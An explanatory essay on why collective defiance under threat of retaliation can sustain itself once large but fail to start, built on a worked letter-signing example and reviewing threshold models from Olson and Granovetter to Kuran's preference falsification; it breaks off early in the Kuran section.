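# Safety in numbers in collective action: why participation under threat of retaliation can last once it is large yet fail to begin

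## The basic problem: speaking out when punishment is spread over those who speak

Safety in numbers, in the study of collective action, is the idea that people who defy an authority together each run less risk than someone who defies it alone. Economists and political scientists use it to explain strikes, street protests, revolutions and open letters. An authority can punish only so many people, because police have a limited number of cells and an employer who dismisses too many staff can't keep the work going. Each person's chance of punishment therefore falls as more people take part.

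If that is right, a large group of people who are already speaking out may well keep going, since each is fairly safe as long as the others continue. Starting is harder, because whoever speaks first has no one to share the risk. The same group, with the same opinions and the same boss, might stay silent for years, or nearly all of its members might speak out.

### A letter and a hundred colleagues

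Suppose a hundred colleagues all object to one of their employer's policies, and each must decide whether to sign a letter criticizing it. Signing is worth 10 to each of them, in units that can measure both self-respect and a lost promotion. Anyone the employer punishes for signing loses 50, and this loss is called the *retaliation cost*, written C. The employer can punish at most ten people, whom it picks at random from the signers. This limit is its *punishment capacity*, written B. A colleague who doesn't sign neither gains nor loses anything.

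If n people sign, a signer's chance of punishment is 10/n, or certainty when n is ten or less. The expected cost of signing is therefore

C × min(B/n, 1) = 50 × min(10/n, 1),

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers in the brackets. Jehiel and Leduc (2026), in *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests*, use the same rule for a government that can arrest up to B protesters, chosen uniformly at random. The fall in each person's risk as the list gets longer is the *dilution of punishment*.

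| Signatures | Chance of punishment | Expected cost | Net gain from signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50 | −40 |
| 10 | 100% | 50 | −40 |
| 20 | 50% | 25 | −15 |
| 40 | 25% | 12.5 | −2.5 |
| 50 | 20% | 10 | 0 |
| 70 | 14.3% | 7.1 | +2.9 |
| 100 | 10% | 5 | +5 |

Dilution starts with the eleventh signer, because the employer can punish all of the first ten. Someone on a list of ten is therefore in as much danger as someone who signs alone. The eleventh signature lowers each signer's expected loss by about 4.5, while the hundredth lowers it by only 0.05.

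Beyond ten signatures, the total punishment doesn't fall either, because ten people lose 50 each however long the list gets. If everyone signs, ninety colleagues each gain 10 and ten each end up 40 worse off, for an average gain of 5. This calculation assumes that people care only about the average. Somebody with a mortgage might reasonably turn down a one-in-ten chance of losing 50 even though the average favours signing. For a staff made up of such people, the employer's threat would be a stronger deterrent than it is in this calculation.

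### Two equilibria and a tipping point

An *equilibrium* is a level of participation at which nobody gains by changing their own choice. Silence is an equilibrium because a colleague who signs alone gains 10 and loses 50. Full participation is also an equilibrium. When everybody else signs, a colleague who signs too gains 10 and expects to lose 5, so dropping out would mean giving up a net gain of 5.

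Silence is an equilibrium even if each colleague knows that the other ninety-nine agree, because the first to sign would face the punishment alone. In *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts*, a study of how employees and others can speak up under threat of retaliation, Cashman (2026) likewise observes that everyone may know an established practice has many private opponents while nobody is willing to become its first public critic.

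To see what happens between the two extremes, suppose that the letter goes out for new signatures every month, and that each colleague expects about as many as last month. After a month with sixty signatures, each colleague expects to lose 8.3 by signing, less than the 10 it is worth, so everybody signs. After a month with forty, the expected loss is 12.5, so nobody signs. Fifty is the *tipping point*, the unstable level of participation above which numbers grow and below which they shrink.

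(In whole people, fifty is not quite an equilibrium. The fifty signers break even, but a holdout who joined would be the fifty-first and would gain 0.2. The exact version has every colleague toss a fair coin and sign on heads. Someone deciding whether to join the resulting list faces an expected cost of 10, to many decimal places, and so has no reason to prefer either choice. Game theorists call this a mixed-strategy equilibrium. It is just as fragile as the headcount of fifty: if the coins came up heads 51% of the time, the expected cost would be 9.8 and everyone would want to sign for certain.)

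Silence and full participation are both *stable*, meaning small disturbances die out. If thirty people forget to sign one month, the remaining seventy each face an expected cost of 7.1, so the thirty have good reason to sign again. If five people sign an otherwise empty letter, the employer punishes all five and nobody else signs.

Full participation in the letter is therefore *self-sustaining*, meaning that signing remains each person's best choice once most of the others sign. Participation is *self-starting* if it grows from zero without an outside push, because some people will act alone and bring in others. The letter is not self-starting, because nobody will sign it alone. An outside push would have to produce about fifty signatures at once or prevent the employer from retaliating until the count had passed fifty.

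Cashman explains the difficulty by distinguishing a safe destination from a safe path. A hundred signatures is a safe destination in the sense that everybody on the list expects to do better than by staying silent. But a letter that collects public names one at a time has to pass through every length from one to forty-nine, and at each of those lengths the signers would be better off silent. They might hope that others will join soon, but if the employer retaliates quickly, later signatures come too late to help them.

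### How far the result depends on the numbers

Full participation is an equilibrium whenever signing is worth more than 5, the expected penalty on a full list. Silence stops being an equilibrium only when signing is worth more than 50, the penalty for signing alone. Between 5 and 50, both outcomes are possible, and the number of signatures at the tipping point is 500 divided by the value of signing. The rest will follow after about twenty-five signatures if colleagues value signing at 20, but only after more than eighty if they value it at 6.

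The gap between 5 and 50 is wide because the number of people the employer can punish affects only the lower figure. If the employer could punish one person instead of ten, the expected loss for each person on a full list would drop from 5 to 0.5, and the tipping point would fall from fifty signers to five. But a lone signer would still face certain punishment and lose 40 on balance, so no one would have a reason to go first, and silence would remain an equilibrium.

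Ruling out full participation takes much more capacity. The employer of a hundred people would need to be able to punish more than twenty of them, and the employer of a thousand would need to be able to punish more than two hundred. Jehiel and Leduc prove that when everyone chooses at the same time, full participation is an equilibrium if the authority's capacity, as a share of the population, is smaller than the net benefit of taking part divided by the retaliation cost. For the letter, the first ratio is 10/100 and the second is 10/50, so the condition is comfortably met. They conclude that in large populations the authority needs a very large capacity to be sure of deterring everyone.

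The pattern does not require a fixed capacity of ten. Tabarrok (1997), in *A Simple Model of Crime Waves, Riots, and Revolutions*, assumed only that the chance of punishment falls as total crime rises. Police become overstretched, courts clog and prisons fill, so the authorities punish a smaller proportion of offenders, and perhaps less severely. He applied the same assumption to riots, strikes and revolutions.

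In that model, as in the letter, people's choices are *strategic complements*, meaning that each person is more willing to act when more others act. Small changes can therefore have large effects. If one person turns to crime, everyone else's risk falls slightly, a few of them commit a little more crime, and the first person's own risk falls in turn. In one version of the model, a change that would by itself lead somebody to commit one extra crime raises the total by n crimes, where n is the number of people. Tabarrok gets that figure by setting the feedback just below the strength at which the equilibrium would become unstable, so it illustrates how large the effect can be in principle and is not an estimate.

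Tabarrok's model can also have several equilibria with very different crime rates, so a temporary push can have a lasting effect. When the governor of Indiana sent state troopers into the city of Gary, critics said that crime would return to its old level once the troopers left. Tabarrok replied that they were assuming there was only one equilibrium. On the New York subway, cleaning a few cars at a time failed because vandals repainted them, while a campaign that cleaned nearly all the cars in a short time had lasting results. These are anecdotes, and other things may have changed in New York. But the logic is the same as in the case of the letter, except that here the authorities do the pushing, and they push numbers below a tipping point instead of above one.

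### When a larger group is a safer one

So far the employer has retaliated for certain. In practice the length of the list may affect whether it retaliates at all. A signer's risk is then the product of two quantities:

risk per head = (chance of a crackdown when n people sign) × (share of the n signers whom the employer punishes).

If the authorities can punish only a fixed number of people, doubling the list from twenty signers to forty halves the share punished in a crackdown. But if the chance of a crackdown also doubles, signers are no safer, and if it more than doubles, they are worse off. Adding signers therefore makes each one safer only if the chance of a crackdown rises proportionally less than the number of signers.

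Biologists have a closely related condition for animals that live in groups. Inman and Krebs, in *Predation and group living*, distinguish an "encounter effect", where predators' detection of prey does not rise in proportion to group size, from a "dilution effect", where each individual is less likely to be attacked. Their review discusses whether living in a group benefits animals only when both effects operate together. If a herd a hundred times as large attracted a hundred times as many lions, its members would gain nothing from dilution.

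The condition implies that participation can begin even when numbers give no protection. Suppose the chance of a crackdown is exactly n in 100, so that the employer almost always ignores a single signature and always reacts to a full list. From ten signatures upward, each signer's risk is then 10%, however long the list gets. Everybody still signs, because a lone signer faces only a 1% chance of losing 50, which is an expected loss of 0.5, and nobody's expected loss ever goes above 5. Silence depends on a threat to small groups, which this employer rarely punishes.

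An employer that ignores short lists but reacts sharply to longer ones produces an intermediate outcome. Suppose it does nothing up to twenty-nine signatures and always retaliates from the thirtieth. The first twenty-nine people sign safely. The thirtieth would face an expected loss of 16.7 and does not sign, so the letter stalls at twenty-nine. A hundred signatures would still be an equilibrium if the colleagues could get there.

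Real authorities do seem to react to the size of a protest. Reynolds-Stenson (2017) reports that researchers have consistently found that the threat a protest poses to political elites strongly predicts repression, and protest size is one of their measures of threat. This is evidence that crackdowns become more likely as crowds grow. But these studies often measure police presence and action at a protest rather than the risk to each person there, so they don't settle whether individuals become less safe. A larger protest can attract more repression and still be safer to attend. Suppose a crowd grows from 100 to 1,000 and the chance of a police response doubles from 30% to 60%. If the police can arrest ten people, each protester's risk of arrest falls from 3% to 0.6%.

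The chance of a crackdown may also fall as numbers grow. Repression is costly for the government too, and in *The Punisher's Dilemma*, de Mesquita, Myatt and colleagues (2023) theorize that a higher cost makes it less willing to repress larger resistance. In Cashman's model, the opponent weighs the cost of retaliating against the likely gain, and knows that a larger group is more likely to withstand an attack. The chance of suppression is the chance that the opponent attacks multiplied by the chance that the attack succeeds, and both fall as the group grows. If growth cut the chance of an attack from 80% to 40% and the chance of success from 50% to 25%, the chance of suppression would fall from 40% to 10%, even without a limit on the opponent's capacity. However, Cashman assumes that larger groups are harder to suppress, and acknowledges that the model does not derive safety in numbers for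 every strategy an opponent might use.

Cashman calls safety in numbers "monotone protection", meaning that an extra participant never makes an existing one less safe. That assumption can fail because of who joins. A widely disliked co-signer may damage the reputation of everyone else on a letter, and a vulnerable one may make the whole group easier to defeat. In Cashman's three-person example, the first person is safe with either of the others alone but not with both. There is then no single largest safe group, and somebody has to decide whom to leave out.

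Dilution also disappears if the authority can punish everyone. An employer willing to dismiss every signer has a capacity of a hundred, so the expected loss from signing is 50 however many people sign, and full participation is no longer an equilibrium.

Penalties that fall on signers and non-signers alike work differently. Suppose the employer cancels a bonus worth 50 to each member of staff as soon as one name appears on the letter. The first signer still loses a net 40, and costs each of the others 50. But once the bonus has gone, signing carries no further penalty and is still worth 10, so everyone else has reason to sign. The tipping point is a single signature, after which there is an equilibrium where all hundred sign and all are worse off than if they had kept quiet. Any colleague who foresees this has a strong motive to talk the first signer out of it.

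Such collective penalties are familiar from ordinary life. *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* mentions fenced-off parks and pandemic curfews, imposed because of a few trespassers. Economists have written less about these penalties than one might expect. *Of Sinners and Scapegoats* (2023), a law review article on the economics of collective punishment, notes that the standard model of crime typically considers a single offender and so leaves out punishing innocent people as a policy tool.

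The employer's capacity to punish can also grow with the number of signers. If it hires outside lawyers whenever a list gets long, and can therefore punish one signer in four however long the list is, each signer's expected loss is 12.5 whether twenty people sign or a hundred, and nobody signs. Tabarrok concedes that governments put more resources into enforcement as crime rises, but replies that the public reaction appears to be slow. That is plausible for police budgets, which legislatures revise once a year, but less so for an employer, which may need only one more email to punish another signer. An employer's limit is more likely to be the number of people it can do without.

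No general rule determines which of these effects prevails. Bar-Gill and Harel (2001), in *Crime Rates and Expected Sanctions*, examined how the amount of crime affects the punishment an offender should expect, and concluded that the effects vary in both direction and size. The letter's formula describes an authority that has a fixed capacity, retaliates whatever the size of the group, and chooses its targets at random. If the authority chooses them in some other way, the calculation changes again.

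### Success, credibility and free riding

Numbers can also matter apart from punishment, because a letter with eighty names may be more likely to change the policy. In that case signing becomes more valuable as the list grows, whereas dilution reduces each signer's expected punishment. Jehiel and Leduc include both effects. Their protesters benefit more from joining when more others join, so if all of them had to choose at the same moment, they might all stay at home even with no police to fear. (If they decide one after another and care enough about the future, they all join.) The hundred colleagues' benefit is fixed at 10, so without the employer's threat they would all sign, even if they had to choose at the same moment. One effect can also occur without the other in practice, since, as Tabarrok points out, a striker's risk of punishment falls with the number of strikers even if the strike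 fails.

A long list is also more convincing. Cashman notes that named signers give a statement credibility and show that they are willing to stand behind it. One way to separate this persuasive effect from protection is to ask whether a trustworthy anonymous count would work as well. If the employer would drop the policy on learning that ninety of its hundred staff object, a poll is enough and nobody needs to take a risk. The poll might also make the employer less inclined to punish critics, but by itself it doesn't dilute the risk to the next person who speaks openly, because it puts no other names beside theirs.

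Free riding, the obstacle that Mancur Olson and Gordon Tullock made central to the study of collective action, works in the opposite direction. If the employer gives in, all hundred colleagues enjoy the better policy whether or not they signed. Someone who cares only about the policy would prefer that others sign, and has less reason to sign the more names there already are. These choices are *strategic substitutes*, meaning that each person is less willing to act when more others act. The 10 in the example has to be something that only signers receive, such as the satisfaction of having spoken. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues describe both views of protest in *Protests as Strategic Games* (2017), and note that much recent theory assumes complements, with costs that fall or benefits that rise as turnout grows. Both forces can act on the same person. If the letter needs forty names to succeed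 and a colleague expects eighty, signing is safer than it would have been at forty but also makes less difference.

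## From free riding to thresholds, 1965 to 1978

The first economic theory of revolt did not account for safety in numbers. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that rational people leave a costly collective effort to others if they will share in the results anyway. Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024), in *Revolutions and rational choice*, restate his argument as it applies to rebellion: since everyone who dislikes the regime would rather somebody else did the fighting, nobody rebels. Tullock (1971) built on Olson's argument in *The paradox of revolution*, and economists have used that title as the name for the problem ever since.

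In simplified form, joining a revolt is worthwhile only if

p × G + S > K.

Here G is what a better government would be worth to the person, and p is how much their joining raises the chance of getting it. S is the value of whatever only participants receive, and K is the expected cost of taking part. In a country of millions, p is close to zero. Suppose a new government is worth 1,000 to someone, in the units of the letter example, and their joining raises the chance of success by one in a million. Their expected benefit from the new government is then 0.001, which almost any risk of prison outweighs.

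Making the regime twice as bad would raise that figure only to 0.002. In *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, Apolte (2015) considers the most durable part of Tullock's work to be this conclusion that theory gives no reliable link between how badly off a population is and how likely it is to revolt. On this view, the people who do join are those with a large S, such as officers who expect a post in the next government. Tullock therefore expected dictators to fall to coups by insiders and thought stories of popular uprisings were mostly myth.

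Yet large numbers of people have sometimes taken part in revolutions. Courtois and his co-authors review fifty years of proposed explanations, beginning with Olson's suggestion that participants receive private rewards, and find none entirely satisfactory.

Olson takes K as given. If K falls as more people take part, free riding doesn't go away, because p × G is still negligible and S still has to outweigh the remaining risk, but S can be much smaller. The satisfaction of having stood up to a dictator may not be enough to make someone face the police alone, but it may be enough in a crowd of a hundred thousand.

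Tullock knew about such satisfactions but doubted that they could be decisive. Apolte puts Tullock's view and the later threshold models into one framework, where the government is less likely to survive the more people rebel, and punishes them only if it survives. Suppose, in a simplified version, that the government's chance of survival is 100% if nobody rebels and falls by one point for each 1% of the group who do, that the penalty is 50, and that the reward is 10. There is a tipping point at 80% of the group if rebels get the reward whatever happens, and at 83% if they get it only when the government falls, as with a promised ministry. Tullock differs from the threshold theorists mainly in the size of the group, which he always took to be a small circle around the dictator.

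### Crowds and neighborhoods

The idea that a choice may depend on how many others make it predates the 1970s. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* traces an early version to Herbert Simon, who in 1954 asked whether a pollster could predict an election correctly if some voters switch to whichever candidate leads the poll. He found that several predictions could be self-fulfilling, so a trusted pollster might be able to choose the winner.

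The economist Thomas Schelling did the most to generalize the idea. In papers from 1971 and 1972, he studied households that differ in the racial mix they will accept in their neighborhood. When one household leaves, the mix changes for those who stay, and the least tolerant of them may leave next. A neighborhood that looked stable can therefore change its racial mix quickly, which Schelling called tipping. In 1973 he applied similar reasoning to hockey helmets and concealed weapons, and his book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978) extended it to applause, jaywalking, bank runs and political revolutions.

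In 1974 the sociologist Richard Berk published a game-theoretic account of crowds. His crowd contained militants and moderates, who all had to decide at the same moment whether to act. Each person's decision depended on what the others seemed likely to do, so enough of them had to reach the same favorable judgment before the crowd would act. Berk therefore looked for the explanation of a riot in the period before it began, when members of the crowd were trying to change one another's minds.

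Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, admired this work but objected to both assumptions. Real crowds contain many more than two kinds of people. In a model where everyone decides at once, nothing that happens after the first broken window can affect the outcome, but people in a real square can see who has already joined.

### Granovetter's model

Granovetter, also a sociologist, started from the claim that the cost of joining a riot declines as the riot grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one person. He cited Berk for this claim. People differ in how much safety they want and in how much they get out of rioting, so they join at different points. He defined a person's *threshold* as the proportion of the group who would have to join before that person did. At that point, the perceived benefits of joining begin to exceed the perceived costs.

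Someone with a threshold of zero, whom Granovetter called an instigator, will riot alone. A respectable citizen with a lot to lose from an arrest may have a threshold of 80% or 90%, and someone with a threshold of 100% will never join. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it, since a small group of strikers is easy to fire. A threshold combines all of a person's reasons into one number, so two people with the same threshold may have different politics.

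The model needs only the distribution of thresholds. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or less, and let r(t) be the share who have joined by time t. If 60% have joined by now, then everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will be in the riot at the next step. In general,

r(t+1) = F(r(t)).

An equilibrium is a level r at which F(r) = r, which means the people willing to take part at that level are exactly the people already taking part.

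A graph can show this process, with today's participation, x, on the horizontal axis and tomorrow's, F(x), on the vertical axis. The two are equal along the 45-degree line. A vertical line from today's participation meets the curve at the height of tomorrow's. A horizontal line from that point meets the 45-degree line where x equals tomorrow's participation, and repeating the two steps from there gives the following day's. Participation grows wherever the curve is above the 45-degree line and shrinks wherever it is below.

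Suppose the curve crosses the line from above at 70%. At 68% the curve is above the line, so participation rises, and at 72% it is below the line, so participation falls. That makes 70% a stable equilibrium. If the curve instead crosses from below at 30%, participation falls from 28% and rises from 32%, so 30% is a tipping point. The slope of the curve near the crossing determines how fast this happens. A shortfall of ten people becomes about four at the next step if the slope is 0.4, and about twenty-six if it is 2.6.

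In Granovetter's examples, a riot starts with no participants and nobody who joins it leaves, so participation climbs to the first point where the curve crosses the line from above and stops there. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* points out that Schelling looked for all the possible equilibria, the levels of participation that sustain themselves once reached. Granovetter's method finds the level that participation can reach on its own from zero, which may be far below the highest equilibrium.

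### One rioter or a hundred

Granovetter's best-known example has a hundred people milling around in a square, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two rioters bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all hundred have joined.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends with one participant. The two crowds differ by one point in one person's threshold, yet Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker watched by solid citizens.

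This spread of thresholds is artificial, and its curve runs along the 45-degree line, so any gap between thresholds stops the process. Granovetter therefore also tried normal (bell-shaped) distributions. He kept the average threshold at 25 in a crowd of 100 and varied the standard deviation, a measure of how widely thresholds are spread. As the standard deviation rises toward 12.2, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. Just beyond 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100. With wider spreads, it declines toward 50 because more people have thresholds too high for a crowd of 100 to meet.

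When the spread is small, the curve crosses the line three times, and a riot that starts from nobody stops at the lowest crossing. With a standard deviation of 10, for instance, the crossings are near 1, 14 and 100. This crowd produces about one rioter on its own, but if fifteen people started together, nearly all of the hundred would join. As the spread increases, the two lower crossings move together, meet at the critical value and disappear. Beyond that value, the riot grows until almost everyone has joined, which produces the jump.

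Chance also matters, because each crowd is only a sample of the population. Suppose that in a large city exactly 1% of people have each whole-number threshold from 0% to 99%, and that crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of these crowds contain no instigator (someone with a threshold of 0%). Another 14% contain one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1%. So in about half of the crowds at most one person riots, although everyone would riot in a crowd with exactly the city's mix of thresholds.

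Granovetter used this to reinterpret a finding about American cities in the 1960s. The sociologist Seymour Spilerman had found that the number of racial disorders in a city depended mainly on the size of its black population, and hardly at all on local conditions. If each incident has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, a town with one incident has a 90% chance of avoiding a large riot, while a city with ten has only a 35% chance, even if the two places have identical distributions of thresholds.

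He also tried giving friends more influence than strangers. A person with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 rioters in a crowd of 100 stays out. But if the person has twenty friends in the crowd, fifteen of them rioting, and counts each friend double, the perceived share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. Friendship can also keep a riot from growing. In simulations of the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result under most settings was a single rioter, because the person with the next-lowest threshold often gave extra weight to friends who were not rioting.

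All these examples take the thresholds as given. Granovetter said he was not trying to explain where preferences come from. He used the falling risk of arrest to motivate the model but did not calculate anything from that risk, so he left open whether a real threat of retaliation would produce thresholds like his.

### The letter again, with colleagues who differ

The letter example can be used to derive thresholds from the threat itself. The employer can still punish ten people, and each person punished still loses 50, but the hundred colleagues now differ in how much they value signing. These values are spread evenly from 0 to a maximum, v. The calculation treats the number of people as continuous, and each colleague expects the same number of signatures as last month.

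When n people sign, with n above ten, each signer's expected loss is 500/n. Someone who values signing at w will therefore sign once n exceeds 500/w. A value of 10 gives a threshold of 50 signatures, and a value of 25 gives a threshold of 20. A colleague who values signing at less than 5 won't sign even a full list, while anyone who values it at more than 50 will sign alone.

Unlike Granovetter's crowd, whose thresholds run from 0 to 99, this distribution has a gap. A colleague whose value is just under 50 needs slightly more than ten signatures, and one whose value is just over 50 needs none, so nobody has a threshold between one and ten. The gap exists because dilution starts only with the eleventh signer. A much smaller gap, made by changing one person's threshold from 1 to 2, was enough to stop Granovetter's riot.

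If x is the share who signed last month, the share willing to sign this month is

F(x) = 1 − 5/(v × x) when x is at least 10%, and

F(x) = 1 − 50/v when x is less than 10%,

with zero in place of any negative result. Setting F(x) equal to x in the upper range gives x² − x + 5/v = 0, so the equilibria above ten signatures are

x = ½ ± ½ √(1 − 20/v).

For v = 25, the solutions are about 28% and 72%. No one signing is a third equilibrium, since nobody values signing at 50 or more. The slope of the curve is about 2.6 at 28 signatures, so that is the tipping point, and about 0.4 at 72, so that equilibrium is stable. If 30 people sign in the first month, about 33, 40, 50, 60, 67 and 70 sign in the following months, and the number settles at 72. If 25 sign in the first month, 20 sign in the next and none in the month after.

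| Highest value of signing, v | Starting from silence | Tipping point | High equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | none | none |
| 25 | 0 | 28 | 72 |
| 40 | 0 | 15 | 85 |
| 53 | 6 | 11 | 89 |
| 60 | 91 | none | 91 |

The high equilibrium exists only if v is at least 20. Below that, the expression under the square root is negative, and even a list with everybody's name on it would lose names month by month until none were left. An empty list needs a much higher v to grow. Until v passes 50, nobody will sign alone. Between 50 and about 55.6, fewer than ten people sign, which is too few to lower anyone's risk of punishment, so the list stalls. Just above 55.6, more than ten sign, each faces slightly less than certain punishment, and the list grows to about ninety. With v at 60, it goes from nothing to 17 names, then 50, then 83, and ends at 91.

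So when v is between 20 and 55.6, a large group of signers would last but would never form by itself. The lower limit depends on dilution. The upper limit depends on how many people would sign even if they were sure to be punished. For a group to form by itself, that number must exceed the number of people the employer can punish, whatever the distribution of values.

If the employer could punish one person instead of ten, the lower limit would fall from 20 to 2, but the upper limit would fall only from 55.6 to 50.5. The limits meet when the employer can punish half the staff. There is then a single equilibrium for every v, and the number of signers rises gradually as people care more.

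The range in which both outcomes are possible is narrower when the colleagues value signing differently. When they all valued it equally, both silence and a full list were equilibria for any value between 5 and 50. When values are spread evenly, the corresponding range for the average value is 10 to 27.8. Starting is easier because the keenest people care twice as much as the average person, but continuing is harder because the least interested drop out, which raises the risk for everyone else.

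By the same arithmetic, a temporary crackdown could have a permanent effect. With v at 25 and 72 people signing, the list would shrink but survive if the employer raised the penalty from 50 to 62, and would collapse if the penalty reached 63. Returning the penalty to 50 wouldn't bring the signers back, because silence is also an equilibrium at 50. The penalty would have to fall below 22.5 before a list could form by itself again.

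These figures depend on colleagues looking only at last month's total. People who foresee that a list of thirty will grow to seventy might sign sooner, and people who expect it to collapse might not sign at all. The even spread of values is also a simplification. If most of the staff didn't care about the issue but a dozen would happily be fired over it, those dozen would exceed the employer's capacity to retaliate, but quite possibly nobody else would sign.

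### Other distributions and the luck of the draw

Granovetter saw little point in working through many distributions of thresholds without evidence about which one to expect. Yin (1998), in *Equilibria of Collective Action in Different Distributions of Protest Thresholds*, compared normal, skewed and two-peaked distributions for political protest and related the patterns to different kinds of domestic confrontation. Two peaks are a natural way to describe a divided society, and they could limit how far protest spreads. If thirty people have thresholds from 0 to 29 and the other seventy have thresholds of 40 or more, protest starts easily but stops at thirty people.

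*Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (Fontanari, 2026) calculates exactly how much depends on chance in a group of limited size. In a group of N people, one is certain to act, and everyone else's threshold is drawn at random from a uniform distribution. For a group of 100, there is a 37% chance that nobody follows the instigator and a 1 in N chance, or 1%, that everyone does. On average, about twelve people participate. The average share of the group that participates is approximately √(π/2N), which shrinks as the group grows. In a population of a million, it is about an eighth of 1%.

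Granovetter's domino riot is therefore very unusual even when the city has exactly the right mix of people. At every stage, the number of people with thresholds at or below the current number of rioters must be greater than that number, or the riot stops. The same condition appears in a mathematical puzzle about parking, in which each of n drivers has a favorite space on a one-way street with n spaces and takes the next free space if the favorite is occupied. If drivers choose their favorites at random, the chance that all of them find a space is (n+1)^(n−1)/n^n, or about 2.7/n. For Granovetter's random crowds of 100, which may contain several instigators, the chance that everyone joins the riot is 2.7%.

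Fontanari shows that an even spread of thresholds is the borderline between full participation and almost none. He uses distributions of the form F(x) = x^α, where α = 1 is an even spread and low thresholds become scarcer as α rises. In an infinite population, a single instigator brings in everybody if α is slightly below 1 and practically nobody if it is slightly above. In a finite population of N people, the change is more gradual and happens over a range of α whose width is proportional to 1/√N.

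A bloc of people who are almost impossible to persuade makes the onset smooth instead of abrupt. In one of Fontanari's examples with such a bloc, his approximation has only about one person in a thousand ending up joining when α is 0.9. Without the bloc, everybody would join at that value of α.

Fontanari at first also argued that the order of recruitment stops mattering in very large populations. If enough people had thresholds low enough for a given turnout, the chain of recruitment would reach it without breaking. After a published comment pointed out a flaw in this kind of approximation, Fontanari (2026) revised the analysis in November in *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model*. He now separates the probability that all the recruits have low enough thresholds from the probability that those thresholds are close enough together to carry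 the process through every stage. When high thresholds are more common than low ones, the second probability can shrink exponentially as the population grows. His main results for the borderline case still hold.

The revision makes a lucky start in a reluctant group look even less likely. If F(x) = x², for example, only one person in a hundred has a threshold below 10%, and the average threshold is two-thirds. Under the November formulas, the chance that one instigator eventually brings in half or more of such a group of 100 is less than one in a trillion.

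### People who sometimes act out of character

Random mistakes can also help collective action start. In Granovetter's model, people follow their thresholds exactly and never join until enough others have. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people make occasional mistakes. A person might join before their threshold is reached, or stay out or drop out after it is. In their main simulations, people departed from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average.

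Occasional mistakes in following thresholds made the simulated crowds more predictable. Macy and Evtushenko drew 100 groups of 100 people from Granovetter's critical case, with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. When people made occasional mistakes, every group reached full participation, usually within 25 steps. If nobody had the next threshold needed to keep participation growing, somebody eventually joined by mistake and filled the gap.

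The effect was stronger in large groups. Groups of 1,000 reached full participation in about ten steps, while groups of ten remained nearly as unpredictable as before. A larger group has fewer accidental gaps in its thresholds and more people who might act unexpectedly. Macy and Evtushenko also found that mistakes could start participation in some groups that had too few instigators. They call this spontaneous instigation and suggest it as a possible explanation for surprises such as the Arab Spring. In their simulations, mistakes never stopped a cascade that would otherwise have succeeded.

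This is the best argument in the threshold literature against the claim that participation can't start by itself. Its strength depends on the width of the gap. In Granovetter's critical case, the curve barely touches the 45-degree line, so a few extra people are enough. In the letter with v at 25, nobody's threshold is below 20. If each colleague had a 3% chance of signing by mistake in a given month, about three would typically do so, and the chance of twenty doing so in the same month would be less than one in ten billion.

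Mistakes also carry no penalty in these simulations. If an employer punished the first three people who signed by accident, the other ninety-seven would have a reason to be more careful, and further mistakes would become rarer. Spontaneous instigation seems most plausible where early participants risk little, or where a group is already close to starting.

### How large a push

A group that can't start by itself needs some people who will act however few others do. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, calculate how many, replacing the single instigator with a committed group that never withdraws. In their main example, where most people have middling thresholds (F(x) = 3x² − 2x³), the critical size of the committed group is one-ninth of the population. Participation stalls at about 17% if 10% are committed, but everybody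 joins if 12% are.

At exactly one-ninth, half of very large populations stall at about a quarter participation and the other half reach full participation. In smaller populations, the chance of success at that point is somewhat below half, and the shortfall shrinks so slowly as populations grow that it is still visible in simulations with ten million people. An organizer who had measured everybody's threshold perfectly could still mispredict the outcome for a group near the critical size.

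One-ninth is much less than the ordinary tipping point for the same distribution, which is one-half, because the committed people stay. Others slowly join them, and each new recruit adds to the total that the next person sees. If people instead turned out once and then followed their own thresholds, at least half of the population would have to turn out, or numbers would fall back. After everyone has joined, the committed group could go back to behaving like the rest and participation would still hold.

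The same is true of the letter, though the saving is smaller. With v at 25, a one-time push has to produce more than 28 signatures. But 21 colleagues who sign every month whatever happens are enough to make the list grow to about 80, if the others' values still run evenly from 0 to 25. Each of the 21, however, begins with a 48% chance of punishment and has to keep signing while the list grows.

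## Hidden discontent and the revolutions of 1989

An organizer has to know everyone else's threshold to know how many committed signers a letter needs, and people who fear punishment have good reason to hide theirs. The economist Timur Kuran built a theory of revolution on this difficulty. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he tried to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everyone at the time but looked inevitable soon afterwards. Within months of its publication, communist governments were falling across Eastern Europe, and he applied the theory to them in *Now out of Never* (1991).

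Even people with every reason to pay attention were surprised. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left Iran, a CIA study found that the country was an island of stability. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would put down the unrest. That December, his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Early in 1917, Lenin told a Swiss audience that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's great explosion. The Tzar fell within two months.

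### Private and public preferences

Kuran places political positions on a line from 0, the government's program, to 1, the opposition's. Each person has a private preference, x, the position they would take in a secret ballot, and a public preference, the position they express. *Preference falsification* means expressing a public preference that differs from one's private preference because of social or official pressure.

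People in the model weigh their reputation against their integrity. Each side rewards its supporters, and the reward grows with the share of the population on that side. But pretending is unpleasant, and it becomes more unpleasant the further it is from what the person really thinks. As in Tullock's theory, nobody considers what the revolution would bring.

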